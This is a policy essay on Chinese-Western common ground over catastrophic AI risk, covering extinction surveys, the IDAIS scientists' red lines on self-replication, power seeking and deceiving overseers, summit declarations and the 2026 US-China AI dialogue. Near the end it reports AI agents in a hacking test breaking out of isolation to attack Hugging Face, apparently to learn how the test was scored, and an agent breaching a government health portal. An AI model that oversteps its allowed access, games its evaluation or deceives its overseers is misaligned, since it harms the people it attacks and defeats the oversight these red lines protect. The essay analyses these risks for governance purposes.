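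An American official who expects Chinese dominance in AI to bring lasting tyranny might similarly accept a considerable risk of catastrophe to prevent it. AI would also weaken Russell's best argument, that tyrannies end, if it replaced the soldiers and clerks who can refuse a tyrant's orders. People who expect this have reason to fear tyranny more than Russell did, and so to take greater risks to avoid it.

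### Governments that put their own rule first

Russell did not doubt that Hitler, in his last days, would have preferred the end of humanity to surrender. This was speculation, because Hitler had no means of ending humanity. But in March 1945, with the war lost, he ordered the destruction of much of Germany's remaining industry and transport, which its people would need to survive after the war.

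In Moscow in November 1957, Mao Zedong told other Communist leaders that even if a nuclear war killed half of mankind, the other half would remain, imperialism would be gone and the whole world would become socialist. He may have been bluffing to convince his enemies that they couldn't frighten him. But if he meant what he said, he was ready to accept an enormous catastrophe as long as humanity survived and his cause won.

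A government that cares most about staying in power still wants to keep its monopoly on force, so it also wants to prevent a loss of control over AI. It has less reason to worry about a disaster that would mainly kill people whose support it does not need.

Such a government is most dangerous when it expects to fall anyway. A dictator who will probably lose power, and perhaps his life, may gamble on an untested AI system because he has little left to lose. In the two-state example, he would lose almost as much from being left behind as from a catastrophe, so he would race at nearly any level of risk. The common-ground argument therefore works much better for governments that feel secure.

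### What surveys find about extinction

*The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) reports a survey of 183 members of the American public, 78 per cent of whom said human extinction would be bad.

Schubert and colleagues then used a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit to test whether people consider extinction uniquely bad. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of people, and a catastrophe that kills everyone. Those who ranked them in that order, from best to worst, then judged whether the difference was greater between the first two outcomes or between the last two. The first difference involves four times as many deaths as the second. But only extinction ends humanity's future, so someone who cares mostly about future people should find the second difference greater.

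Other participants answered altered versions of the question. In one, the victims were zebras. In another, people became sterile instead of dying. A third included a reminder to consider the long-term consequences, and in a fourth, survivors would have a long future without war, crime or sadness. The table gives the percentage who found the second difference greater, counting only those who had ranked the outcomes as expected. The last column is for people who named reducing existential risk as their most important cause.

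| Version | British public (1,251 people) | American public (855) | Oxford students (196) | People devoted to reducing existential risk (71) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 23 | 19 | 37 | 86 |
| Zebras | 44 | 35 | – | – |
| Sterility | 47 | 29 | – | – |
| Reminder of the long term | 50 | 39 | – | – |
| Very good future | 77 | 67 | 77 | 95 |

Most people in the first three groups did not find extinction uniquely bad in the basic version. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people concentrate on the immediate victims and neglect the long term. People who did better on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. Partly for that reason, the researchers suggest that more people might change their minds if they thought about it more carefully.

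This is plausible, but the reminder may also have suggested to participants which answer the researchers expected, and even then, no more than about half gave that answer. The percentages leave out everyone who ranked the outcomes in another order, as about a third of the Oxford students did in the basic version. Some of them may have thought a ruined world with few survivors would be worse than no people at all.

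People who focus on the victims and people who focus on the future both want to prevent a virus that would kill 80 per cent of humanity, so their disagreement hardly matters for an agreement on AI-assisted epidemics. It matters more for a danger that would ruin the future without harming people now living, such as a slow and permanent loss of control over AI.

Coleman and colleagues extended this research to China. They surveyed 185 Americans in July 2022 and 143 Chinese people in February 2023. About 69 per cent of the Americans and 70 per cent of the Chinese thought that extinction in the next 100 years would be bad, while 6.5 and 9.1 per cent, respectively, thought it would be good. The median estimate of the chance of extinction was 5 per cent among the Americans and 15 per cent among the Chinese, a difference that was not statistically significant.

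The similarity is encouraging for the common-ground argument, but with samples this small the true shares could easily differ by ten percentage points. The participants came from online panels, and the researchers excluded 59 of the 202 Chinese recruits for failing an attention check. The survey also didn't measure the views of officials, who would be the ones to negotiate.

Coleman and colleagues also asked how likely extinction would have to be for preventing it to be the highest priority. The median answer was 30 per cent in the United States and 40 per cent in China. In both countries, most people set a threshold higher than their own estimate of the risk, so by their own standards preventing extinction should not be the highest priority.

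In the 2022 survey, 63 per cent of the Americans agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be society's "very highest priority" when asked about it by itself. But when 251 other Americans ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. People's answers depend heavily on whether the question reminds them of what else they could spend the money on.

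These priorities were also hard to change. In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, some first considered a risk that would kill everyone in a city of a million. This lowered their median threshold for extinction from 20 per cent to 9.5 per cent, but it did not significantly change how they divided resources between preventing extinction and other issues. A short lesson on multiplying probabilities by stakes did not change that division either. A government could therefore struggle to get voters to accept large sacrifices to prevent extinction, even though most would agree that extinction is bad.

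### From staying alive to a rule for AI

A treaty might require independent experts to test every frontier model for signs that it would resist shutdown. An official who wants to stay alive would still need several other reasons to support this rule.

People who value their own survival have reason to value their group's survival only if they depend on its other members or care about them. Hobbes and Hart argue from dependence, since each person needs the others' restraint and some of their help. But dependence gives the strong little reason to protect people who can neither help nor harm them. That reason has to come from care, such as a parent's for a child or a Confucian's for ancestors and descendants.

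It is harder to move from valuing the survival of one's own group to valuing the survival of humanity. Hobbes compared kings to gladiators with their weapons pointed at each other. But he thought their rivalry caused much less misery than individuals suffered without a government, because kings protected their subjects' work at home. On this view, rivalry between states was tolerable as long as most people could live safely within their borders.

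A contagious virus can spread across borders, so even a selfish government has a reason to help prevent outbreaks abroad. But self-interest would give China little reason to prevent an AI system from disabling a power grid in Texas. It would need some moral concern for foreigners. Russell appealed to the rights of neutral countries, and Mencius urged rulers to extend the care they gave their own elders and children to other people's. Rival states can probably agree more easily on how a virus spreads than on what they owe each other's citizens.

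The last step, from valuing humanity's survival to supporting the rule on testing, depends mostly on facts and trade-offs. The official has to believe that AI systems could escape control, that the test would detect the danger, and that other countries would carry it out honestly. The official also has to think the rule's benefits outweigh its drawbacks. Someone who expects the next model to speed up the search for cancer drugs might oppose a year's delay because they want to save lives, so both sides of that dispute would be appealing to survival.

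*Ahead of Beijing* (Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, 2026) describes the three Americans' trip to Shanghai and Beijing in April 2026 to discuss loss of control over AI with Chinese audiences. Mark Beall, who heads the AI Policy Network, drew on Western and Confucian traditions to argue that the moment demands "restraint and stewardship". The account gives his conclusion without his reasoning, so it is hard to judge how much the Confucian part contributes. Jonas's argument from ignorance and the Confucian duty to descendants could both support his conclusion.

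An engineer could not tell from stewardship alone what to monitor, and the other two travellers addressed that gap. Karson Elmgren presented technical ways to oversee AI systems, including layered monitoring and research into how models work internally. Steven Kelly, a former FBI agent, presented a method adapted from intelligence agencies' practice of watching for early signs of a crisis. Even an official who rejected Beall's philosophy and cared only about his own country could use that method. Kelly and colleagues report finding a basis for structured dialogue, but they do not say whether their Chinese listeners accepted the philosophy or mainly wanted the warning signs.

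## What Chinese and Western scientists have agreed on

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) provide better evidence of what Chinese and Western scientists have agreed on than private conversations like those in Shanghai and Beijing. Each of the five IDAIS meetings since 2023 has ended with a signed statement in English and Chinese, while outsiders can rarely tell what the two sides accepted in private. Four computer scientists started the series: Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University in Beijing.

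If the common-ground argument is right, the scientists should have been fairly exact about catastrophes and left AI ethics out. The table shows that they did not leave ethics out completely.

| Meeting | Main danger | Main proposals | Where contested values come in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | Misuse and loss of control | Registration, audits, a promise of red lines | AI should follow "appropriate norms and values" |
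| Beijing, March 2024 | Misuse and loss of control | Five red lines | AI should not "unduly" gain power; people should share the benefits |
| Venice, September 2024 | Misuse and loss of control | An international body, proof of safety, research on verification | Engineers should protect "the public interest" |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Deception and loss of control | Red lines that others can verify, safer designs | AI should follow human values |
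| London, April 2026 | Cyberattacks and biological attacks by non-state actors | Testing, controlled access, stronger defences | Monitoring needs "appropriate safeguards for user privacy" |

### Oxford and the word "appropriate"

The first group met at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford, just before the British government's AI Safety Summit. IDAIS (2023) warned that AI might soon help terrorists develop weapons of mass destruction and that future systems might escape human control. The signatories wanted governments to register powerful models, including open-source copies, and to monitor large data centres. They also wanted governments to define red lines, meaning things that AI must never do or be able to do, though they did not yet say where the lines should be. They wanted governments to shut down any system that crossed one, along with all its copies.

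The scientists also wrote that advanced AI should follow its designer's intent "as well as appropriate norms and values". A Chinese regulator could take this to mean core socialist values, an American company could take it to mean free expression, and neither would have to change its chatbot. Wong would call the phrase an open norm. It added ethics to a statement about safety, but the scientists could agree on it only because they didn't specify which norms and values they meant.

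The same problem affects their warning that even well-aligned AI could "destabilize or disempower existing institutions". A Party official might think first of the Communist Party, and a Chinese dissident might not consider its loss of power a catastrophe.

CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, a press release from Russell's research centre, prints the statement in both languages. The English version calls AI safety "a global public good", while the Chinese calls it a common interest of the whole world (*gongtong liyi*, 共同利益). Economists use "public good" for something that benefits everybody, including those who haven't contributed to it, so each party is tempted to let others provide it. "Common interest" doesn't imply this temptation. By the Venice meeting, the Chinese version used the economists' term (*gonggong chanpin*, 公共产品), which better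 fits the two-state example, where both states want safety but may still race.

### Beijing's five red lines

The group drew its lines at the second meeting. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists five:

1. **Replication or improvement:** a system must be incapable of duplicating or upgrading itself without "explicit human approval and assistance".
2. **Power seeking:** no system should act to "unduly increase its power and influence".
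3. **Weapons:** no system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction or to violate the biological or chemical weapons convention.
4. **Cyberattacks:** no system should be able to carry out, autonomously, cyberattacks that cause "serious financial losses or equivalent harm".
5. **Deception:** no system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross the other four lines.

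The first line depends on what counts as explicit approval. When many people log on to a chatbot, its company's software may start extra copies automatically, under an arrangement the company approved months earlier. Few people would worry that nobody approved each copy. But suppose an engineer tells an AI agent to improve the next model overnight, and it trains a successor with abilities she had not expected. She approved the task, but she did not approve a system with those abilities. The scientists clearly meant to cover such cases, because they applied the line to new systems "of similar or greater abilities" as well as to exact copies. They did not say how specific the approval must be. China and the United States could negotiate this without discussing their political values, although companies that hope to automate their own research would have a large stake in the answer.

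The word "unduly" in the second line requires much more judgment. An AI agent that runs a company's advertising might request a larger budget because its campaign is working. That would increase its influence, but hardly more than its job requires. If the agent secretly took over a bank's computers, nearly everyone would say it had gone too far. The cases in between are harder, such as a chatbot that wins millions of people over to a political cause. Deciding whether its influence is undue requires a view about who may persuade whom, and Beijing and Washington disagree about that. The line also covers only the system's own power, so an obedient surveillance program that increases the interior minister's power does not cross it.

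Researchers can partly measure what the weapons line forbids by giving some novices a chatbot and others only an internet connection, then comparing how well each group plans a laboratory procedure. Somebody still has to decide how large a difference is "substantial". A more serious difficulty is that the line applies to all "actors", including governments. China and the United States both have laboratories that design nuclear weapons, and read literally, the line forbids any AI system that would help them much. The two governments would be unlikely to accept this, even though professors could easily sign it.

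"Serious financial losses" is easier to define. How serious a loss is depends on who bears it, but negotiators could set a threshold, as California's legislators did at $1 billion. "Equivalent harm" would take longer to define, because negotiators would have to decide, for example, how many days without hospital records equal a given sum of money.

The deception line protects the other four, because tests prove little if a model can fool its examiners. It covers systems that deceive them "consistently", but a single deception at the decisive moment might do as much damage. The line does not cover lies to ordinary users, so the scientists did not have to agree on which falsehoods a chatbot may tell the public.

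Three of the red lines (on replication, cyberattacks and deception) limit what a system is able to do, even if it never does it. This is very strict, because a model that finds software flaws for engineers to repair can also find them for an attacker, and banning the ability would rule out the useful product too. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong Ting of Tsinghua University expects continued disagreement over where to place red lines and which abilities to restrain. Dong thinks independent checks can make deception harder but cannot take the politics out of the technology.

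The Beijing signatories did take a position on the burden of proof, an issue that divides California from the European Union. Developers would have to show convincingly that their systems will not cross the lines. The signatories also proposed that countries should have access to global markets only if an international audit found their domestic rules adequate. They wanted institutions to ensure that "benefits are shared broadly", which Chinese officials also stress. This is a demand about distributive justice, but the statement does not specify who would owe what to whom.

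### Venice and the means of checking

In Venice the scientists turned to what governments would need in order to enforce such lines. Gardels reproduces their recommendations in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*.

The scientists proposed early-warning thresholds, which a model would reach before it reached a red line. For example, if the red line is enabling a novice to make a dangerous virus, the early-warning threshold might be the ability to solve most of the problems that trained virologists meet in the laboratory. A model below the threshold would need only limited tests. The developer of a model above it would have to submit a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that the design makes harm unlikely. States could forbid further training until independent experts approved the safety case. The scientists wanted safety cases because tests alone give only a rough understanding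 of a model.

The scientists also proposed an international body through which national authorities would agree on minimum measures, such as registering models. National rules could vary, as long as each country recognized the others' as comparable. This is close to Sunstein's idea of agreement on particulars. China could keep testing its chatbots for subversive content, and the United States could ignore the results, provided that each trusted the other's tests of whether AI models could help someone make pathogens.

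The scientists recognised that the main difficulty was getting states to trust each other. They called for funds to develop ways for one state to check another's claims about its AI without learning its secrets, for instance through audits, software records or devices built into chips. In the two-state example, such checks would help most at moderate levels of risk. The signatories' call for research did not mean that governments already had reliable methods.

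### Shanghai and London

According to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, the signatories of the Shanghai statement emphasized that some current AI systems already show the ability and tendency to undermine their creators' efforts to control them. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* points out that earlier statements had placed such risks largely in the future. Concordia's chief executive, Brian Tse, signed the Shanghai statement. The signatories asked for thorough safety tests before and after release, systems that are safe by design, and red lines whose observance others could verify. This time the red lines concerned behaviour, so a model would cross one by doing something forbidden, not merely by being able to do it.

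Deception by AI is a promising subject for rivals to agree on because every developer, whatever its politics, wants its model to report honestly to its own engineers. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who signed the statement, made a similar point that week in the Chinese business outlet Yicai Global's *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks at WAIC*. He said all countries share a concern with keeping AI from replacing people, though their interests diverge on other matters.

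Nine months later, in London, the scientists focused on terrorists and criminals. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) prints their full statement. They predicted that, on current trends, non-state actors with very little capacity would gain some of states' cyberattack capabilities within a year. They thought biological misuse would follow more slowly. They mentioned loss of control only at the end, among the later risks for which cyberattacks should serve as a warning, and proposed no red lines.

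The proposals are also more practical than earlier ones. Governments and developers would agree on the levels of hacking ability that trigger tests and a delayed release, and would write them into a legal agreement instead of relying on voluntary promises. Trusted defenders would get the model early and repair the flaws it found before attackers could exploit them. The scientists considered such delays especially important for open models, because nobody can recall them once they are downloaded. To prevent biological attacks, developers would remove the most dangerous material from the training data of open models, and companies that make synthetic DNA would have to screen their orders.

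The scientists said they changed the subject because the new one was more urgent, and AI systems had indeed become much better at hacking. But the new subject was also easier to agree on, as we would expect from the two-state example. We can't tell from the text how much this influenced them.

Even here, the proposed measures raised contested ethical questions. The signatories wanted developers to check users' identities and watch for misuse, with "appropriate safeguards for user privacy throughout". As in Oxford, the word "appropriate" leaves the standard open. The signatories also wanted to restrict the most dangerous biological capabilities to users such as researchers at vetted institutions, which would require someone to decide which institutions qualify.

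Filtering training data is a particularly awkward case. China Media Project describes Chinese standards, issued in March 2025 in the name of AI safety, that require developers to filter training data and red-team their models, which means deliberately trying to provoke bad answers. These methods also help keep a chatbot within the Party's limits on information. An inspector who checks that a company has removed instructions for altering viruses needs much the same powers as one who checks that it has removed essays on democracy. Chinese and Western scientists can agree on filtering as a method, but we can't infer from their agreement what a government will filter.

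### Differences between the English and the Chinese

The English and Chinese versions of the London statement differ slightly. In the English, the scientists recommend that states recognize the common threat and "commit to prevention efforts". In the Chinese, they recommend that states commit to working *together* on prevention. An American official who wanted only to strengthen American defences could accept the English sentence but not the Chinese one. Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026), an English-language announcement, follows the Chinese version and describes the efforts as "coordinated". The difference may be accidental, since other parts of the English statement call for coordinated action.

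The English and Chinese footnotes define "non-state actor" differently. The English footnote covers individuals, criminal groups and other "non-governmental entities" that intend to misuse AI and are able to. The Chinese footnote covers those who act without a government's authorization. Suppose a government secretly hires a private company to attack a foreign power grid. The company would seem to fit the English definition because it is non-governmental, but it does not fit the Chinese one because a government authorized it. Diplomats would have to settle this before they signed anything, because a government that hires hackers would prefer the Chinese definition, while its victims would prefer the English one.

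The closing appeal also differs, referring to trillions of dollars and millions of lives in the English version and to hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives in the Chinese. This looks like a translation error and not a disagreement, but it suggests that nobody's support depended on the figures.

### A red line and a real attack

In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI test of hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents took part, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another. It judged that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

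These agents probably crossed the Beijing line on cyberattacks as it was worded in 2024. People had given them hacking tasks, but nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face, so the attack was autonomous in the sense that matters most. The 2024 wording covers any system *able* to cause serious losses through such an attack, even if this one did not, and agents that can break into a large technology company probably have that ability. If the line applies to behaviour instead, as the Shanghai signatories preferred, the answer depends on whether the losses were serious. That is harder to judge, because an investigator might count only the cost of repairs, or might add the time that Hugging Face's customers spent checking their own systems.

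A regulator in Beijing would have to ask the same questions as one in Washington, because none of them depends on a dispute between Chinese and American values. But nobody had the authority to decide whether the agents had crossed the line, and shared values would not solve that problem. The Oxford signatories wanted a system that crossed the line to be terminated immediately, along with all its copies. OpenAI chose its own response, which was to contain the agents and later pause part of its training for two weeks.

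The incident also complicates the order of dangers in the London statement. The scientists had expected people to misuse AI for cyberattacks first and had treated loss of control as a later risk, but three months after they met, there was a serious cyberattack that no terrorist or criminal had ordered.

### Broader and narrower agreements

In September 2025, between the Shanghai and London meetings, more than 200 former heads of state, diplomats, Nobel laureates and AI experts urged governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026. HOLO's *Global Call for AI Red Lines to End Big Tech Impunity* (2025) quotes one of the organizers, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie of the French Center for AI Safety, as saying that even governments with different plans for AI "must at least agree on what AI must never do".

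The Global Call for AI Red Lines covers much more than the shared disasters that the argument needs. It seeks to prevent "universally unacceptable risks", but the dangers it mentions include disinformation, mass unemployment and systematic human rights violations as well as engineered pandemics. Every government says it opposes human rights violations, but governments disagree bitterly about which acts are violations. Mass unemployment is widely unwelcome, but it is hard to express as something an AI system must never do, since no single system causes it. Naming more dangers may have attracted more supporters, but a government that wanted to sign would still have to ask which dangers the red lines would cover.

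*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (SCAI, 2025) is narrower than any of the IDAIS statements. Its stated purpose is to identify technical research that people broadly agree is valuable. Two laboratories can agree that detecting deception in AI is worth studying without agreeing on what to do with a deceptive model or who should pay if it causes harm. People can therefore settle on research priorities with little agreement on ethics, but such priorities require very little of governments.

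*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) is not wholly independent support for the IDAIS statements. At least eight of its named contributors had signed or would soon sign one, including Brian Tse and Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance programme at Oxford.

### Who signed, and who chose them

The first four IDAIS statements have 106 signatures from only 58 people. Of the 32 who signed in Shanghai, 21 had signed before. Six people signed all four: Bengio, Russell, Yao, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, and the heads of two of the organizations behind the meetings, Adam Gleave of FAR.AI and Fynn Heide of the Safe AI Forum. The statements therefore record one group's developing views more than a series of separate agreements.

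The organizers also had good reason to invite people who would get along. IAPS's guide to running such meetings, *International AI safety dialogues*, recommends choosing participants who will engage constructively, such as those keen to work with others on AI safety. It also suggests inviting people from third countries, so that the Americans and the Chinese are less likely to see the meeting as a contest. This is sensible advice for a productive meeting, but following it makes the resulting agreement less informative about what other AI scientists think. If only a tenth of AI scientists in each country worried about loss of control, and the organizers invited only people from that tenth, everyone at the meeting would share the worry. The philosopher Toby Ord, who signed the Beijing statement, told Silicon UK that there was "remarkable agreement" there on AI safety and red lines. That agreement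 would be stronger evidence of a wider consensus if the organizers had picked the participants at random.

Still, the signatures are a small piece of evidence for the comparative claim. If national values strongly determined people's views of AI catastrophe, the organizers would probably have struggled to find eminent Chinese scientists who shared Hinton's fears, and they evidently did not. In Beijing, 13 of the 24 signatories were Chinese, including the chief executive of Zhipu and ByteDance's head of research. Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, signed in Venice and later signed the Global Call. Zhipu is the company whose model denied that Taiwan had democratized, so its leaders could follow the Party's rules on political speech and still agree with Western scientists that AI must not help anyone build a biological weapon.

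Few other companies were represented. Nobody on the first four lists gave OpenAI, Google, Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek as an affiliation. A researcher from Anthropic signed in Venice and Shanghai, and an adviser to xAI signed in Shanghai. Gardels calls the Venice group "disinterested scientists", which is hard to reconcile with the signatures from Zhipu and Anthropic. He also describes the meeting's consensus as the first of its kind between East and West, although the Oxford signatories had already called AI safety a global public good. Gardels co-founded the institute that hosted the Venice meeting, and the institute's president signed the statement.

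Many of the Chinese signatories had ties to the state. Fu Ying, who signed in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai, is a former vice minister of foreign affairs. Two of the Shanghai signatories were from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state-affiliated research institute. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) lists Yao and two other IDAIS signatories, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi, among the leaders of the China AI Safety and Development Association, which presents itself as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. According to Concordia AI, a Chinese official said in July 2025 that institutions had founded the association with government support.

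These ties make the Chinese signatures weaker evidence of private conviction, because a scientist with an official position has less freedom to dissent. But they also make the signatures better evidence that officials had no strong objection. Western professors are freer to dissent, so Hinton's signature is strong evidence of his own view but doesn't show what Washington would accept.

Influence may also run from the scientists to the state. Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces the association to a small group of Chinese scientists who began to worry about AI in the late 2010s, and says that its founding followed years of "strategic positioning" by influential figures in AI policy. Taking part in international meetings raised their standing, so they may have had professional reasons to sign, as Western scientists may have.

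IDAIS participants have tried to persuade governments directly. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, the organizers' account of the Beijing meeting, reports that senior Chinese officials expressed enthusiasm about the statement. News coverage reposted in Slashdot's *Chinese and Western Scientists Identify 'Red Lines' on AI Risks* went further and took the officials' attendance as tacit endorsement. However, officials can express polite enthusiasm without committing to anything. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) says that statements like those from Oxford and Beijing have informed official negotiations. This is plausible, since the same experts often advise governments, but officials can consider a proposal carefully and still reject it.

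The signatories could also agree more easily because they left out mass surveillance, censorship and weapons that choose their own targets. The Beijing red lines mention none of these, and the London statement is about attackers who are not states. A government could observe all the Beijing red lines while using AI to spy on its citizens and select targets for its bombers. Scientists who wanted officials to listen, especially those returning to Beijing, had an obvious reason to avoid these subjects.

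## Which catastrophic risks governments agree on, and which they dispute

Agreements between governments are a harder test of the common-ground argument than the scientists' statements, because a government that signs a red line on cyberattacks, unlike a professor, may have to restrain its own hackers. Since 2023, governments have produced four summit declarations on AI and several United Nations resolutions, and in 2026 the United States and China opened their dialogue.

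### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The European Union and 28 countries, including China and the United States, signed the Bletchley Declaration. They warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", and were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They also called for fairness, privacy and respect for human rights. They could evidently agree on catastrophic risks without leaving out ethics, but they promised little on either subject beyond research and further meetings.

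At the Seoul summit in May 2024, ministers described what might count as a severe AI risk. Their examples included a model that gives non-state actors meaningful help with chemical or biological weapons, and one that evades human oversight, for instance by copying itself without permission. They agreed to work on thresholds for such risks. China took part in the talks but did not sign. Zhipu, a Chinese company, joined 15 others at the summit in promising to set its own thresholds for intolerable risk, so at least one Chinese developer accepted the idea.

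The French government renamed the next meeting, in Paris in February 2025, the AI Action Summit. The summit's statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI was mainly about access, jobs and energy. China signed it, but Britain and the United States refused. British officials complained that the text was not clear enough in practical terms about global governance and did not adequately address national security. The American vice-president, JD Vance, told the summit he had come to discuss AI's opportunities, not its safety, and warned against excessive regulation.

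More than 80 countries, including Britain, China and the United States, signed the declaration from India's AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. The declaration focused on growth, skills and access to AI. On security, the signatories favoured voluntary measures by industry. Although the United States signed, the head of its delegation told the summit that his government rejected global governance of AI.

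| Summit | Signatories | United States | China | Catastrophic risk in the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Signed | Signed | A central warning |
| Seoul, 2024 (ministers) | 27 countries and the EU | Signed | Did not sign | Specific examples, with work on thresholds |
| Paris, 2025 | About 60 countries | Refused | Signed | Minor |
| New Delhi, 2026 | More than 80 countries | Signed | Signed | Minor |

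The United States and China both signed only the Bletchley text, which was vague about measures, and the New Delhi text, which was vague about both measures and dangers. China did not sign the Seoul text, the most specific of the four on catastrophe. This counts against the common-ground argument, though four summits are very few, and the American government changed between the second and the third. China may also have objected to the other signatories in Seoul rather than to the contents of the text.

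### Chinese officials on loss of control

Chinese leaders have used nearly the same words about control since October 2023, when Beijing's Global AI Governance Initiative called for AI to remain under human control at all times. In September 2024 the first version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework went further, raising the possibility that AI might one day seek power for itself and compete with people for control. At Davos in January 2025 the vice-premier Ding Xuexiang compared AI to a car whose driver cannot accelerate with confidence unless the brakes work.

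The State Council's national emergency plan of February 2025 is better evidence of China's concerns than speeches at Davos, which are for foreigners, because it tells Chinese officials what to prepare for. The plan includes AI *anquan* incidents, but *anquan* means both safety and security, so an official could apply the plan to a leak of personal data without ever considering a runaway system.

Both governments can also endorse "human control" without giving anything up. Each wants AI that obeys its operators, and each can still decide whom those operators should obey.

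### The September agreement

Trade negotiators prepared the 2026 dialogue between the US and China. Days before the Washington summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng agreed to set up formal talks on AI and an "incident line", according to The Standard's *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*. Bessent wanted the two sides to agree next on which dangers were the most serious, and mentioned uncontrollable agents and non-state actors, including cyberattackers. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026), China's commerce ministry announced that the governments had already held a first AI dialogue as part of that month's trade consultations. The White House then promised another exchange by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid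 AI tensions* (2026).

Trump and Xi described their aims differently. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that Trump wrote before the summit that super intelligence would be a big topic, "but I want to leave it exactly where it is", and added that this was China's position too. It also reports that Xi said at the White House that both countries had the ability and the responsibility to keep AI under human control. In China's official account, Xi proposed that the two countries jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI (Stan, *‘Always under human control’*, 2026).

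Three days after the summit, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the dialogue an "important pathway" for global AI governance. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* adds that he wanted the United Nations to have the central role, which Washington opposes. Bessent's topics for the talks were uncontrollable agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors. The governments therefore came close to agreeing on the dangers but disagreed about who should make the rules.

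### How an incident channel might work

Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, that the United States and China would each need a system requiring their large AI companies to report serious incidents before the two governments could warn each other. For example, if a Chinese company's AI agent accidentally broke into an American hospital's network, the company would have to tell Beijing before Beijing could warn Washington. In Triolo's view, the governments would then have to agree on which incidents are serious enough to share, and would probably need technical staff to run the channel.

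Triolo thought a likely trigger for notification would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorized access to websites or other online resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Read literally, Triolo's trigger would have required Washington to tell Beijing about the July attack on Hugging Face, even though American AI agents had attacked an American company, while Chan's would have required this only if the damage was serious enough.

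Australia later announced that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. A channel between Washington and Beijing would have been little use to Australians unless one of the two governments passed the warning on.

Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguished accidents and unexpected behaviour in research from deliberate attacks. She wanted both countries' leaders to learn quickly of incidents that affect nuclear command systems. A government is unlikely to use the channel to confess to an attack, but it might use it to pass off an attack as an accident. The timing of a report could help the other side judge whether it is true. If Beijing reports the hospital incident before the Americans have noticed it, the report is fairly believable, because an attacker would not normally give itself away. The same report would be very weak evidence a week after the Americans had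 found the intruder. A channel for accidents therefore needs a short deadline as well as a threshold.

Reporting also has risks, because a company that explains how its agent got out may reveal how its systems work, and a victim that gives details may reveal its weaknesses. Triolo thought how long the channel lasted would depend on how well the two sides protected sensitive information. Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council, said that September's limited results might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thought the most realistic short-term goal was for the two countries to discuss how each sees the risks and what it can do at home to reduce them.

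### What happened in November

Bessent set out the American plan on 10 November in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgment in command. He also warned against illusions about the countries' differences and said their interests would not always coincide. His position is close to the common-ground argument, even though he is responsible for competing with China.

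The competition continued on 16 November, when the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in foreign data centres that Chinese companies rent. Three days later, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported that Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. According to the Chinese account in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, both sides promised greater cooperation on AI.

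On 20 November Bessent announced something more specific on American television. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him three times on what the leaders had agreed, and his versions differ:

- Humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes.
- AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions".
- Nobody should launch a "major military operation" without human involvement.

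Suppose an officer launches 500 drones in a large offensive, and each drone then chooses its own targets. The first version forbids this, or at least requires a person to be involved in each choice of target. Under the second, it depends on whether one drone's attack counts as a major action or only as part of one. The third allows it because a human launched the operation. "Involved" is also vague, since it covers an officer who approves a computer's list of targets in ten seconds.

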